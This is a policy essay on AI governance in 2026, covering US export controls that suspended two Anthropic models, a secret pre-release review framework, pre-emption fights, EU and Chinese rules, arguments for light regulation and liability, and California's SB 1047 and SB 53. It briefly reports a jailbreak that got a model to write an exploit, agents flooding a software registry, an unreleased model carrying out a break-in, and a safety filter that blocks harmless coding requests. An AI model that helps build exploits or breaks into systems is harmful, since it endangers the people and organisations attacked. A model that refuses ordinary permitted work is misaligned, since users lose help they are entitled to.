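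On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it he repeated his refusal to burden the industry with regulation, then told the security agencies to set up a review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to select those partners.

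One clause states that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement through the order alone. He would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one from Congress. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, read the order as a compromise between the administration's dislike of regulation and its recognition that it had to get involved.

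Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to restrict two Anthropic models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few security partners. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it received an export control directive on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

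Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but if its tests were sound, the government had withdrawn a model from hundreds of millions of people over a capability that other available models shared.

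Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls four days later, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then the company had added a filter that it says stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Bove cites a Politico report that, before the order, Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

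At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the release to around 20. OpenAI called the step short-term and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration approved a broad release.

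Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed doubt that the model had seriously frightened anyone, and suggested that the administration was using the law to hurt Anthropic, which it had been feuding with for almost a year. If so, the June directive is poor evidence that governments can't leave powerful AI alone, because that view implies that officials will act whoever owns the model. But OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the administration, received a milder version of the same treatment two weeks later. Officials may have wanted to punish Anthropic and also been afraid of what these models could do.

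### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls which models companies release even though no law requires a licence. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued in August that the administration was deciding what standards a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could. No single step had created this system, but after June every developer knew what might happen if it refused a request, so "voluntary" no longer meant much. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued in June that a supposedly voluntary testing programme was really an involuntary system of prior approval.

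*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use the latest models. A White House official disputed this, saying that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

Outsiders can't check by reading the rules, because officials did not publish the voluntary framework after finishing it around the beginning of August. Conner returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The questions still open included which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

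Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for them on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, officials said they were withholding all 30 records they had found (60 pages), partly because disclosure could gravely damage national security.

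The government did have to supply a list describing the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through it. One record is the seven-page framework. Another 28 are messages sent to AI companies between June and September, identifying the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. These descriptions weaken the White House's denial, because an administration that clears named partners in writing is deciding who gets a model first, whether or not it also approves the public release.

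### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic have been fighting over how the military may use Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label limits the use of Anthropic's products by military agencies and defence contractors (Fortune, 2026).

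Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

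The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. People who think a hands-off policy can't last reason in a similar way. If a company can change how a model behaves, it has some power over what an army does with it, and an army will not want to depend on a supplier's moral judgment.

But in the Pentagon case the government was trying to remove a limit on dangerous uses, whereas in June it had imposed one. Both actions increased its control over AI, but only the one in June was related to preventing misuse. This is a good reason to separate the prediction that governments will intervene from the prediction that they will favor caution, since people who expect the first often assume the second.

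### Does case-by-case control end the unregulated period?

On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. His officials had taken two models away from the public, which is easier to reconcile with his statement if "regulation" means general rules. His administration had objected to writing rules for everyone but had been quite willing to intervene against particular companies. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had called this a "shadow AI policy".

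Under a general safety rule, every developer knows in advance what it must do and what will happen if it doesn't. Outsiders can read the rule and check whether officials apply it equally. Case-by-case control lacks these features. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government for weeks before launch, but learned from a letter three days after launch that they weren't good enough.

Strictly speaking, Washington has not ended the unregulated period. The August framework for AI models is officially voluntary, and the export controls, which are binding, were not written with AI models in mind. Together they work somewhat like a binding rule, because the threat of export controls gives companies a reason to go along with the framework.

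Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might reply that it hardly matters whether officials used a published rule or a phone call, as long as a dangerous model stays out of criminals' hands. Secret control could even be safer, because a public standard for hacking ability might show attackers where the tests are weak. The government also acted before anyone had reported serious harm from Fable 5, which counts against the idea that governments act only after a disaster.

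This reply would be stronger if the arrangement covered the main dangers. The June order bases its threshold on hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might fall below it. The 30-day review comes before release to outsiders, so a company can use a model internally for as long as it likes without triggering the review. Allen describes the framework as covering models whose code the developer keeps private. If that is right, it exempts open-weight models, which are the only ones that no government can recall.

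The effects of case-by-case control also depend heavily on who exercises it. Conner imagines an administration that names its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves the other party out. With the list secret, voters might never find out. He thinks the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to grant it by law, with compulsory disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court.

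Developers could help bring about such a law, because unpredictable control is expensive for them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After its models became available again, it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. But some companies may come to like the present arrangement, because a company that knows the rules when its smaller rivals don't has less reason to want them published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest developers have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

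American developers of the most capable closed models, such as Mythos 5, can no longer assume that they are free to release them. They still decide what to train, how fast to go and how to use the results internally, so the United States remains much closer to the light-touch scenario than to a national project. Little has changed at the federal level for other models.

Competition also seems to have kept the restrictions short. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned in late June that limits on releases and exports could hand Chinese companies a victory, and within two weeks both restrictions had ended. The United States did delay valuable models while racing China, contrary to a strong version of the competition view. But the delays lasted only 12 to 19 days, so they are only weak evidence against that view.

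### Pre-emption in the United States

Congress could replace case-by-case control with a public rule. It could also override state AI laws and put little or nothing in their place. The only American laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws, so this would lengthen the unregulated period.

By December 2026 Congress had done neither. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal pre-emption move since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

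The most ambitious attempt at a bargain came on 4 June, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in the House of Representatives. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the bill did too little about advanced AI.

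The Democrats' victory in November's midterms probably makes federal pre-emption of state AI laws without a replacement less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of these laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto a bill he regarded as robust regulation.

### The European Union and China

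The EU already has general, public and binding rules on AI. The AI Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect that August, and the European Commission can now enforce them. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

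The EU kept its rules for the most powerful models on schedule and delayed rules for more ordinary uses. That fits the idea that governments care most about powerful AI, but European lawmakers seem to have regulated AI for reasons other than its military power. The AI Act grew out of product safety and fundamental rights law, and it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

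China also has binding rules, such as its security assessments for generative AI, though it still lacks a single law covering AI as a whole. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development onwards, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* on the news site ifeng. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

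Neither the announcement nor the essay is a law, and China's existing rules deal heavily with political content. Still, these documents show that a government can be in a race, want control and publish general rules. The American government therefore chose to keep its framework secret, since AI's importance to national security did not require it.

### Events that would confirm or refute the view

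It would be strong evidence for this view if the US government held back a valuable model for many months, even though the developer was on good terms with the White House and the delay visibly helped a Chinese competitor. That would rule out a political feud as the explanation and show that officials valued control enough to accept helping a competitor. Government control over what companies train, or over how they use models internally, would be stronger evidence still, because the US would then no longer be in the light-touch scenario at all. Aschenbrenner's prediction will have been wrong, at least about the timing, if 2028 ends without anything that people would recognise as a government project.

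The release of a model clearly more dangerous than Mythos 5 without any government review would count against the view if officials did nothing. So would a court ruling that export controls can't be applied to a model in this way, if the administration then looked for no other power. The framework might also fall out of use once attention moves on. Since it has no statute of its own, a future president could drop it without asking Congress.

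Open-weight models will probably test this view before any of this happens. Eventually someone will publish the trained parameters of a model that can hack as well as Mythos 5, and clearing customers one by one will then do little to keep that ability from criminals. A government that can't leave powerful AI alone would have to restrict the publication of such models or try to control the chips that run them. If it instead accepts their spread and tries to fix software faster, that would show that private companies and their users can hold a militarily important technology.

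None of these events would show that governments will protect the public. The evidence to look for is a law that lets officials block an unsafe model, sets a public standard for doing so and gives the developer a right to appeal. The United States could go on controlling releases for years without passing such a law.

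## The view that a lightly regulated period is the better path

Some people would be glad if Congress took years to pass an AI law, because they doubt that lawmakers know enough to write a good one. They don't usually claim that AI is harmless, but they think companies should be free to release new systems without asking permission, and that governments should step in once they know what harm those systems do and why.

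The libertarian writer Adam Thierer in effect recommends an unregulated period when he argues for "permissionless innovation". According to *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, he wants the government to enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards.

People favor a lightly regulated period for different reasons. Some argue from history that rules work better when they follow proven harm. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up, or fear that regulation would itself make a catastrophe more likely. All of them need something to restrain careless companies in the meantime, and the courts are the obvious candidate.

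### Waiting for proof of harm

In *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, a June 2026 brief for the free-market James Madison Institute, Frazier argues that the United States prospered by trying technologies first and regulating them later. In the first of three stages he describes, companies spread the technology while the government lowers barriers and stops established firms from shutting out newcomers. Regulators then identify specific harms and try remedies that they can revise. Finally, legislators extend the remedies that worked to the whole country.

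Railways are one of Frazier's two main examples. Congress did not seriously try to set railway safety standards until 1893, when the country already had about 150,000 miles of track. Frazier thinks the law it passed that year worked because it dealt with one well-documented problem. He contrasts it with the federal commission that went on to regulate railway rates, which he blames for decades of confusion and industry influence. He admits that deploying technology before regulating it led to deaths, especially on steamboats, and that many of the early laws failed.

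Frazier thinks state legislatures are doing things in the wrong order. Connecticut, for example, considered banning minors from using AI companions (chatbots that simulate a relationship) that prioritize agreeing with the user over accuracy or safety. The bill had no expiry date, so it could have stayed in force after the technology or the evidence changed. He prefers the approach in Utah, where a company can negotiate exemptions, lower penalties or time to fix violations in return for sharing information with the state. One company with such an agreement uses AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions.

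Frazier is inconsistent about what history can prove. When people say Congress should have regulated steamboats sooner, he replies that the result is "unknowable", since travellers who avoided steamboats might have died in accidents with horses. By the same reasoning, nobody can know what gains the country would have lost under stricter rules, yet he concludes that more cautious policies "would not have matched" the gains it made.

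His sequence also requires more government than "try first" suggests. He says Congress should have built up its ability to study steamboats, and he blames it for missing research that had already identified boilers as the right target. A government studying AI accidents would likewise need to hear about them. OpenAI filed no formal report when its agents flooded a software registry, so regulators can't count on companies to volunteer everything. The measuring stage probably needs a binding rule, made for AI, that requires companies to report incidents.

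In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, sets a similar test for regulators. He wants them to show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. He thinks the problem should be substantial and usually systemic, so a few alarming examples aren't enough.

Broughel recognises that this method handles catastrophes badly, because almost any cost can look justified by a small chance of saving humanity. He therefore compares two general strategies, prevention (measures such as licences and bans) and resilience (relying on markets to make society richer and better able to cope with whatever happens). Of eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, he judges that resilience is better in four and that either strategy could be better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience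 should be the default.

That conclusion doesn't follow. In two of the four scenarios that favor resilience, artificial general intelligence is impossible or harmless, and in the other two, no policy can achieve the desired outcome. So the comparison shows only that prevention is pointless when there is no harm to prevent or no way to prevent it. Counting scenarios also gives them equal weight, when the choice should depend on how likely each one is and how much is at stake.

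### The Red Flag Acts

Opponents of early regulation often cite a British law of 1865 as a warning. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) describes it in detail. The law required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. One member of Parliament objected that slow engines would obstruct London's traffic more than fast ones, and suggested that ten miles an hour might be better than two.

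Parliament had reasons for concern, since some steam engines on the roads weighed 12 to 14 tons and there had already been fatal accidents in narrow lanes. But the horse-drawn carriage trade and the railways also lobbied hard for limits on a competitor. The law covered anything that moved without animals, so a one-ton motor car later needed the same escort as a 14-ton engine. Parliament ended the flag requirement in 1896 and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

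Many commentators have said that these laws set Britain back three decades in motor cars and caused it to lose its early lead to France, Germany and the United States. Lindsey repeats the claim but says that proving it is beyond the scope of the article.

The dates give some reason to doubt this claim. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced the internal combustion engine to the public between 1882 and 1886. For most of the law's first two decades, there were no petrol cars for it to hold back, and after that it could have delayed them by 10 to 14 years. Both men were German, so Britain may not have had a lead in this technology to lose. The law may still have done earlier damage by discouraging British engineers from building lighter steam vehicles. To show this, a historian would need evidence that they wanted to build such vehicles and gave up because of the law rather than for another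 reason, such as competition from the railways.

With the Red Flag Acts, Parliament wrote a rule with one kind of machine in mind, applied it to very different machines and took 31 years to correct it. An expiry date would have forced Parliament to review the rule much sooner. This is a reason to make early rules easy to revise, but it doesn't show that Parliament should have had no rules for 14-ton engines in country lanes.

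Early rules can also become too weak. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Regulators could have changed the computing threshold but could not have lowered the cost threshold, so the law would have stopped covering powerful models as training became cheaper.

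### AI as normal technology

Lawmakers have more time to decide how to regulate AI if it changes society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that it will. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control.

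"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. A laboratory can make a sudden breakthrough in methods, but the later stages take time. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories and reorganise the work.

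Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most of these systems still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that their developers don't notice. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it used was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they have already spotted the problem.

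Newer figures on adoption are consistent with this. Frazier cites a March 2026 report that nearly 80% of Americans use AI tools, but also a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 2% of businesses used AI to produce goods. He regards slow adoption as a problem because people in places that lag will miss out on higher wages. Narayanan and Kapoor think it gives institutions time to adapt.

But regulation is one reason adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments often enforce caution in high-stakes uses, as when the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. Slow adoption is therefore a poor argument against such rules, because removing them could speed it up. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to remove them, and say that when new high-stakes uses of AI appear, "we can and must regulate them". They also don't object to every law on less dramatic harms. According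 to a review on the legal site Jotwell, their argument does not extend to laws on present problems such as deepfakes.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of their case about jobs but not their optimism about safety. They replied to his *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). According to the reply, Thompson thinks that AI is abnormal because new models can have dangerous abilities their developers didn't expect, and that this justifies restrictions on what companies may release.

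In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. A company has to retrain its staff and reorganise its work before it benefits from AI, but an attacker can use a model on the day it is released. They still oppose restricting releases because they think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction would delay misuse by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models too, and perhaps control what researchers may publish.

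Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 fits all three descriptions. They compare such measures with the American government's attempt to limit encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

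Instead, Kapoor and Narayanan want resilience, which they think takes more deliberate work than Broughel does. The government would, for example, help hospitals, schools and power companies strengthen their computer security, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. AI developers would be lightly regulated, but the state would need money, legislation and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is not known for doing this well. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences. So even if AI spreads slowly, governments may not use the extra time to prepare.

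*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that AI's impacts may be gradual only at first, so gradual impacts can't show that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because it would be too dangerous for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons.

Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the "normal technology" view holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. Strong evidence of that would undermine the argument from slow adoption, and so would the rapid spread of new AI systems through medicine, policing or other fields where mistakes can do serious harm. The most worrying cases wouldn't involve adoption at all, as with the break-in at Hugging Face, which was carried out mainly by an unreleased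 model.

### How regulation could increase the danger

Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still oppose strict regulation. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how with four short stories.

In the first story, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work on a minor flaw in how it recognises faces because a federal agency won't approve the model until she fixes it. In the second, the agency denies computing power to people who want to study how models work, but grants it to big AI companies and military contractors whose requests fit its forms. In the third, a frightened United States bans advanced AI, the research moves to countries that care less about safety, and within four years the world is in the same danger as before. In the last, a licensing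 law eliminates useful open-weight models, so everyone has to buy AI from a few giant companies, which end up practically running the country.

The stories are deliberately exaggerated, and some couldn't happen together. But the author strongly expects more than one of these patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes.

The author expects the reply that lawmakers could write better laws, for instance by exempting small research projects and making the agency concentrate on catastrophic risks, and warns that such a fix may run into the same kind of trouble as the original law, because a coalition with conflicting aims has to pass it. A mild version of the story about forms is already happening in Washington, where the largest developers have read the secret framework for releasing models and most open-source developers have not.

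A better reply is that without the agency, the safety researcher's manager might still take her off the problem, this time to get a product out before a rival. As Kolt (2024) argues, AI companies also tend to invest too little in safety because they are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. Regulation makes things worse only if it diverts more safety work than it adds, which depends on the law. A rule that makes companies test for dangerous abilities, for example, could give the researcher the time she was asking for.

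Broughel argues that a pause would bind well-meaning companies and could give the advantage to rogue states such as North Korea, or to terrorists and hackers who steal advanced AI or build their own. But building a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which terrorists don't have, and a pause would leave fewer advanced models to steal. The argument is much stronger when applied to China, which has capable AI companies. It would be weaker if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, as Kokotajlo believes.

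Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if a country relies on keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands, a cheaper way to train models could suddenly defeat its controls, and the damage would be worse because nobody had prepared. But a government can restrict a model for a few months and use the time to strengthen defences. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

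There is little direct evidence for or against this view, because no country with leading developers has imposed the kind of law these writers fear. If one did, and its researchers and investors left for places with weaker rules, that would support the argument. If they stayed, and the companies' safety teams gained staff and influence, that would be evidence against it.

### Lawsuits instead of regulation

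Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring lawmakers to predict what will go wrong. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes should take any precaution that costs less than the damages it is likely to prevent. The company usually knows its product better than a regulator does, so it may also find cheaper precautions than the regulator would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $20 billion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $50 million on testing. Its expected damages would fall from $400 million to $200 million, so the testing would be well worth the money.

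But suppose the company is worth only $3 billion. It can't lose more than that, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest of the debt. Testing would then save it an expected $30 million instead of $60 million. The public would still gain $200 million from the testing, but the company has no financial reason to spend $50 million on it.

Even a company that could pay the whole $20 billion might skip the testing if victims had trouble proving what caused their losses. If victims could prove it only one time in five, testing would save the company an expected $40 million in damages, less than the testing costs. A victim of hacking may never learn which model the attacker used, especially if the attacker ran a modified open-weight model on a private computer.

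The threat of a lawsuit does nothing to prevent an accident that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. It also does nothing to prevent a lesser catastrophe that might leave survivors with no working courts, or with a developer that has no money to compensate them. These are the outcomes that people who fear AI are most eager to prevent.

Lawmakers and courts could fix some of this. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would demand precautions before an accident, although insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Courts could award extra damages when victims win, to make up for the cases victims can't prove. They could also punish a company more heavily for a small accident that nearly became a huge one. But compulsory insurance for AI developers would be a binding rule made for AI, so people who chose liability to avoid such rules would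 have to compromise.

Courts are now testing OpenAI's liability. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) by the news site Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. Their complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

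These cases support Thierer's view in one respect, since states can sue a powerful AI company while Congress is still debating what an AI law should contain. They also show that holding a company liable can take a long time. Florida sued more than three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a final judgment could take years more.

Causation may also be hard to prove. A record of the conversation can show what ChatGPT wrote to someone who later died by suicide, but a court may still have to decide whether that person would have lived without those messages. Frazier argues against laws on AI companions partly because the link between AI and worsening mental health is much less clear than the link between boilers and explosions. OpenAI's lawyers could make the same point to a jury. If legislatures wait for proof and victims have to rely on the courts, some real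 harms will go without a remedy from either for a long time.

If the plaintiffs win and AI companies make their products safer as a result, that would be good evidence that liability can deal with harms to individual users. Repeated defeats over causation would count against it, as would settlements that didn't lead to safer products. Congress could also shield developers from such suits altogether. But even complete success would be little evidence that liability can deal with pandemics or a loss of control over AI, because liability works best when, as in the OpenAI cases, there are identifiable victims, a known product and a wealthy defendant.

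### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Frazier can present the steamboats as a success because the country survived its mistakes and learned from them. His sequence works only if early harms are small enough to recover from and frequent enough to study. Many of AI's harms are probably like that, including bad medical advice and most fraud. For these, waiting for evidence may well produce better rules, though people will be hurt before those rules arrive.

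Regulation can also cause lasting harm. Broughel's example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply a nutrient the body turns into vitamin A. He says European rules on genetically modified organisms delayed the crop, and a child who went blind from vitamin A deficiency would not have regained her sight when the rules changed. *Radical Optionality* makes the opposite point, that delaying regulation "carries its own risks". Both are right, so neither side can claim its policy is the safe one.

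Still, Parliament could repeal the Red Flag Acts, however slowly, while no government can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. If tests showed that such a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, waiting for proven harm would mean waiting for the pandemic. Test results like that, or an accident that nearly became a disaster, would seriously weaken the case for light regulation of the most capable models, even if AI was spreading slowly and the courts were working well.

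Some supporters of light regulation would allow exceptions. Broughel says that extreme measures can sometimes make sense when the danger is existential, and Kapoor and Narayanan allow precaution if the justification is strong enough. They could consistently favor light rules for nearly everything and still require a model to pass a safety test before its developer publishes it, if nobody could withdraw it afterward. They would then have to say how much evidence of danger they need, and a government would have to be able to collect that evidence before the release.

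## The view that early norms and incidents shape the later rules

On this view, what happens during an unregulated period partly decides the rules that end it, because lawmakers can copy companies' early practices and early accidents give them a reason to act. Every American law written specifically for frontier developers borrows heavily from documents those developers had already published. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require the largest companies to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic had been publishing one voluntarily for two years when the first of these laws passed.

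### How a company's practice becomes a legal duty

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and the results of safety tests. That September Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. By then governments and outside researchers had come to expect such documents, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. California made this commitment a legal requirement in 2025.

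A practice became a shared expectation, then a published commitment, then a law. Each step made the next easier. A company finds it awkward to refuse to make a promise that mostly describes what it and its rivals already do. A legislator who wants to make the promise compulsory can point out that companies already manage to keep it, and can borrow their wording.

The last step matters because nobody can enforce a voluntary promise. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish safety reports on its major new models, but its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about three weeks after the model's release in March 2025. Google faced criticism but no other penalty. In the findings that open *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), California's lawmakers gave this sort of unevenness as a reason for legislating. They credited the major developers with having "already voluntarily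 established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California had first tried something much stricter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have turned several of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, including written safety protocols, tests for dangerous abilities and protection against theft. It would also have added new requirements, such as yearly independent audits.

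Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down completely. It could not have released the model, or used it internally except for training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers renting enough computing power to train such a model.

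Even this bill relied on industry norms. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This comparison would have made a careless developer easier to sue if most other companies tested carefully, but would have helped protect it if they were careless too.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, weakened it somewhat before it passed. In August 2024, after advice from the industry, he removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante's legal note on the bill's progress. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that the Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, despite resistance from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

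Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Wiener's office replied that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

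Newsom's complaint about smaller models probably wasn't decisive. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and puts its main duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company with a dangerous model would escape most of the law. His complaint about strictness explains both decisions much better.

### What the three states enacted

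After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener changed his new bill to "more closely align" with their June 2025 report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its two central requirements, a safety framework and a report on each new model, came from existing practice. A developer can meet the reporting requirement with the system card it would probably have published anyway.

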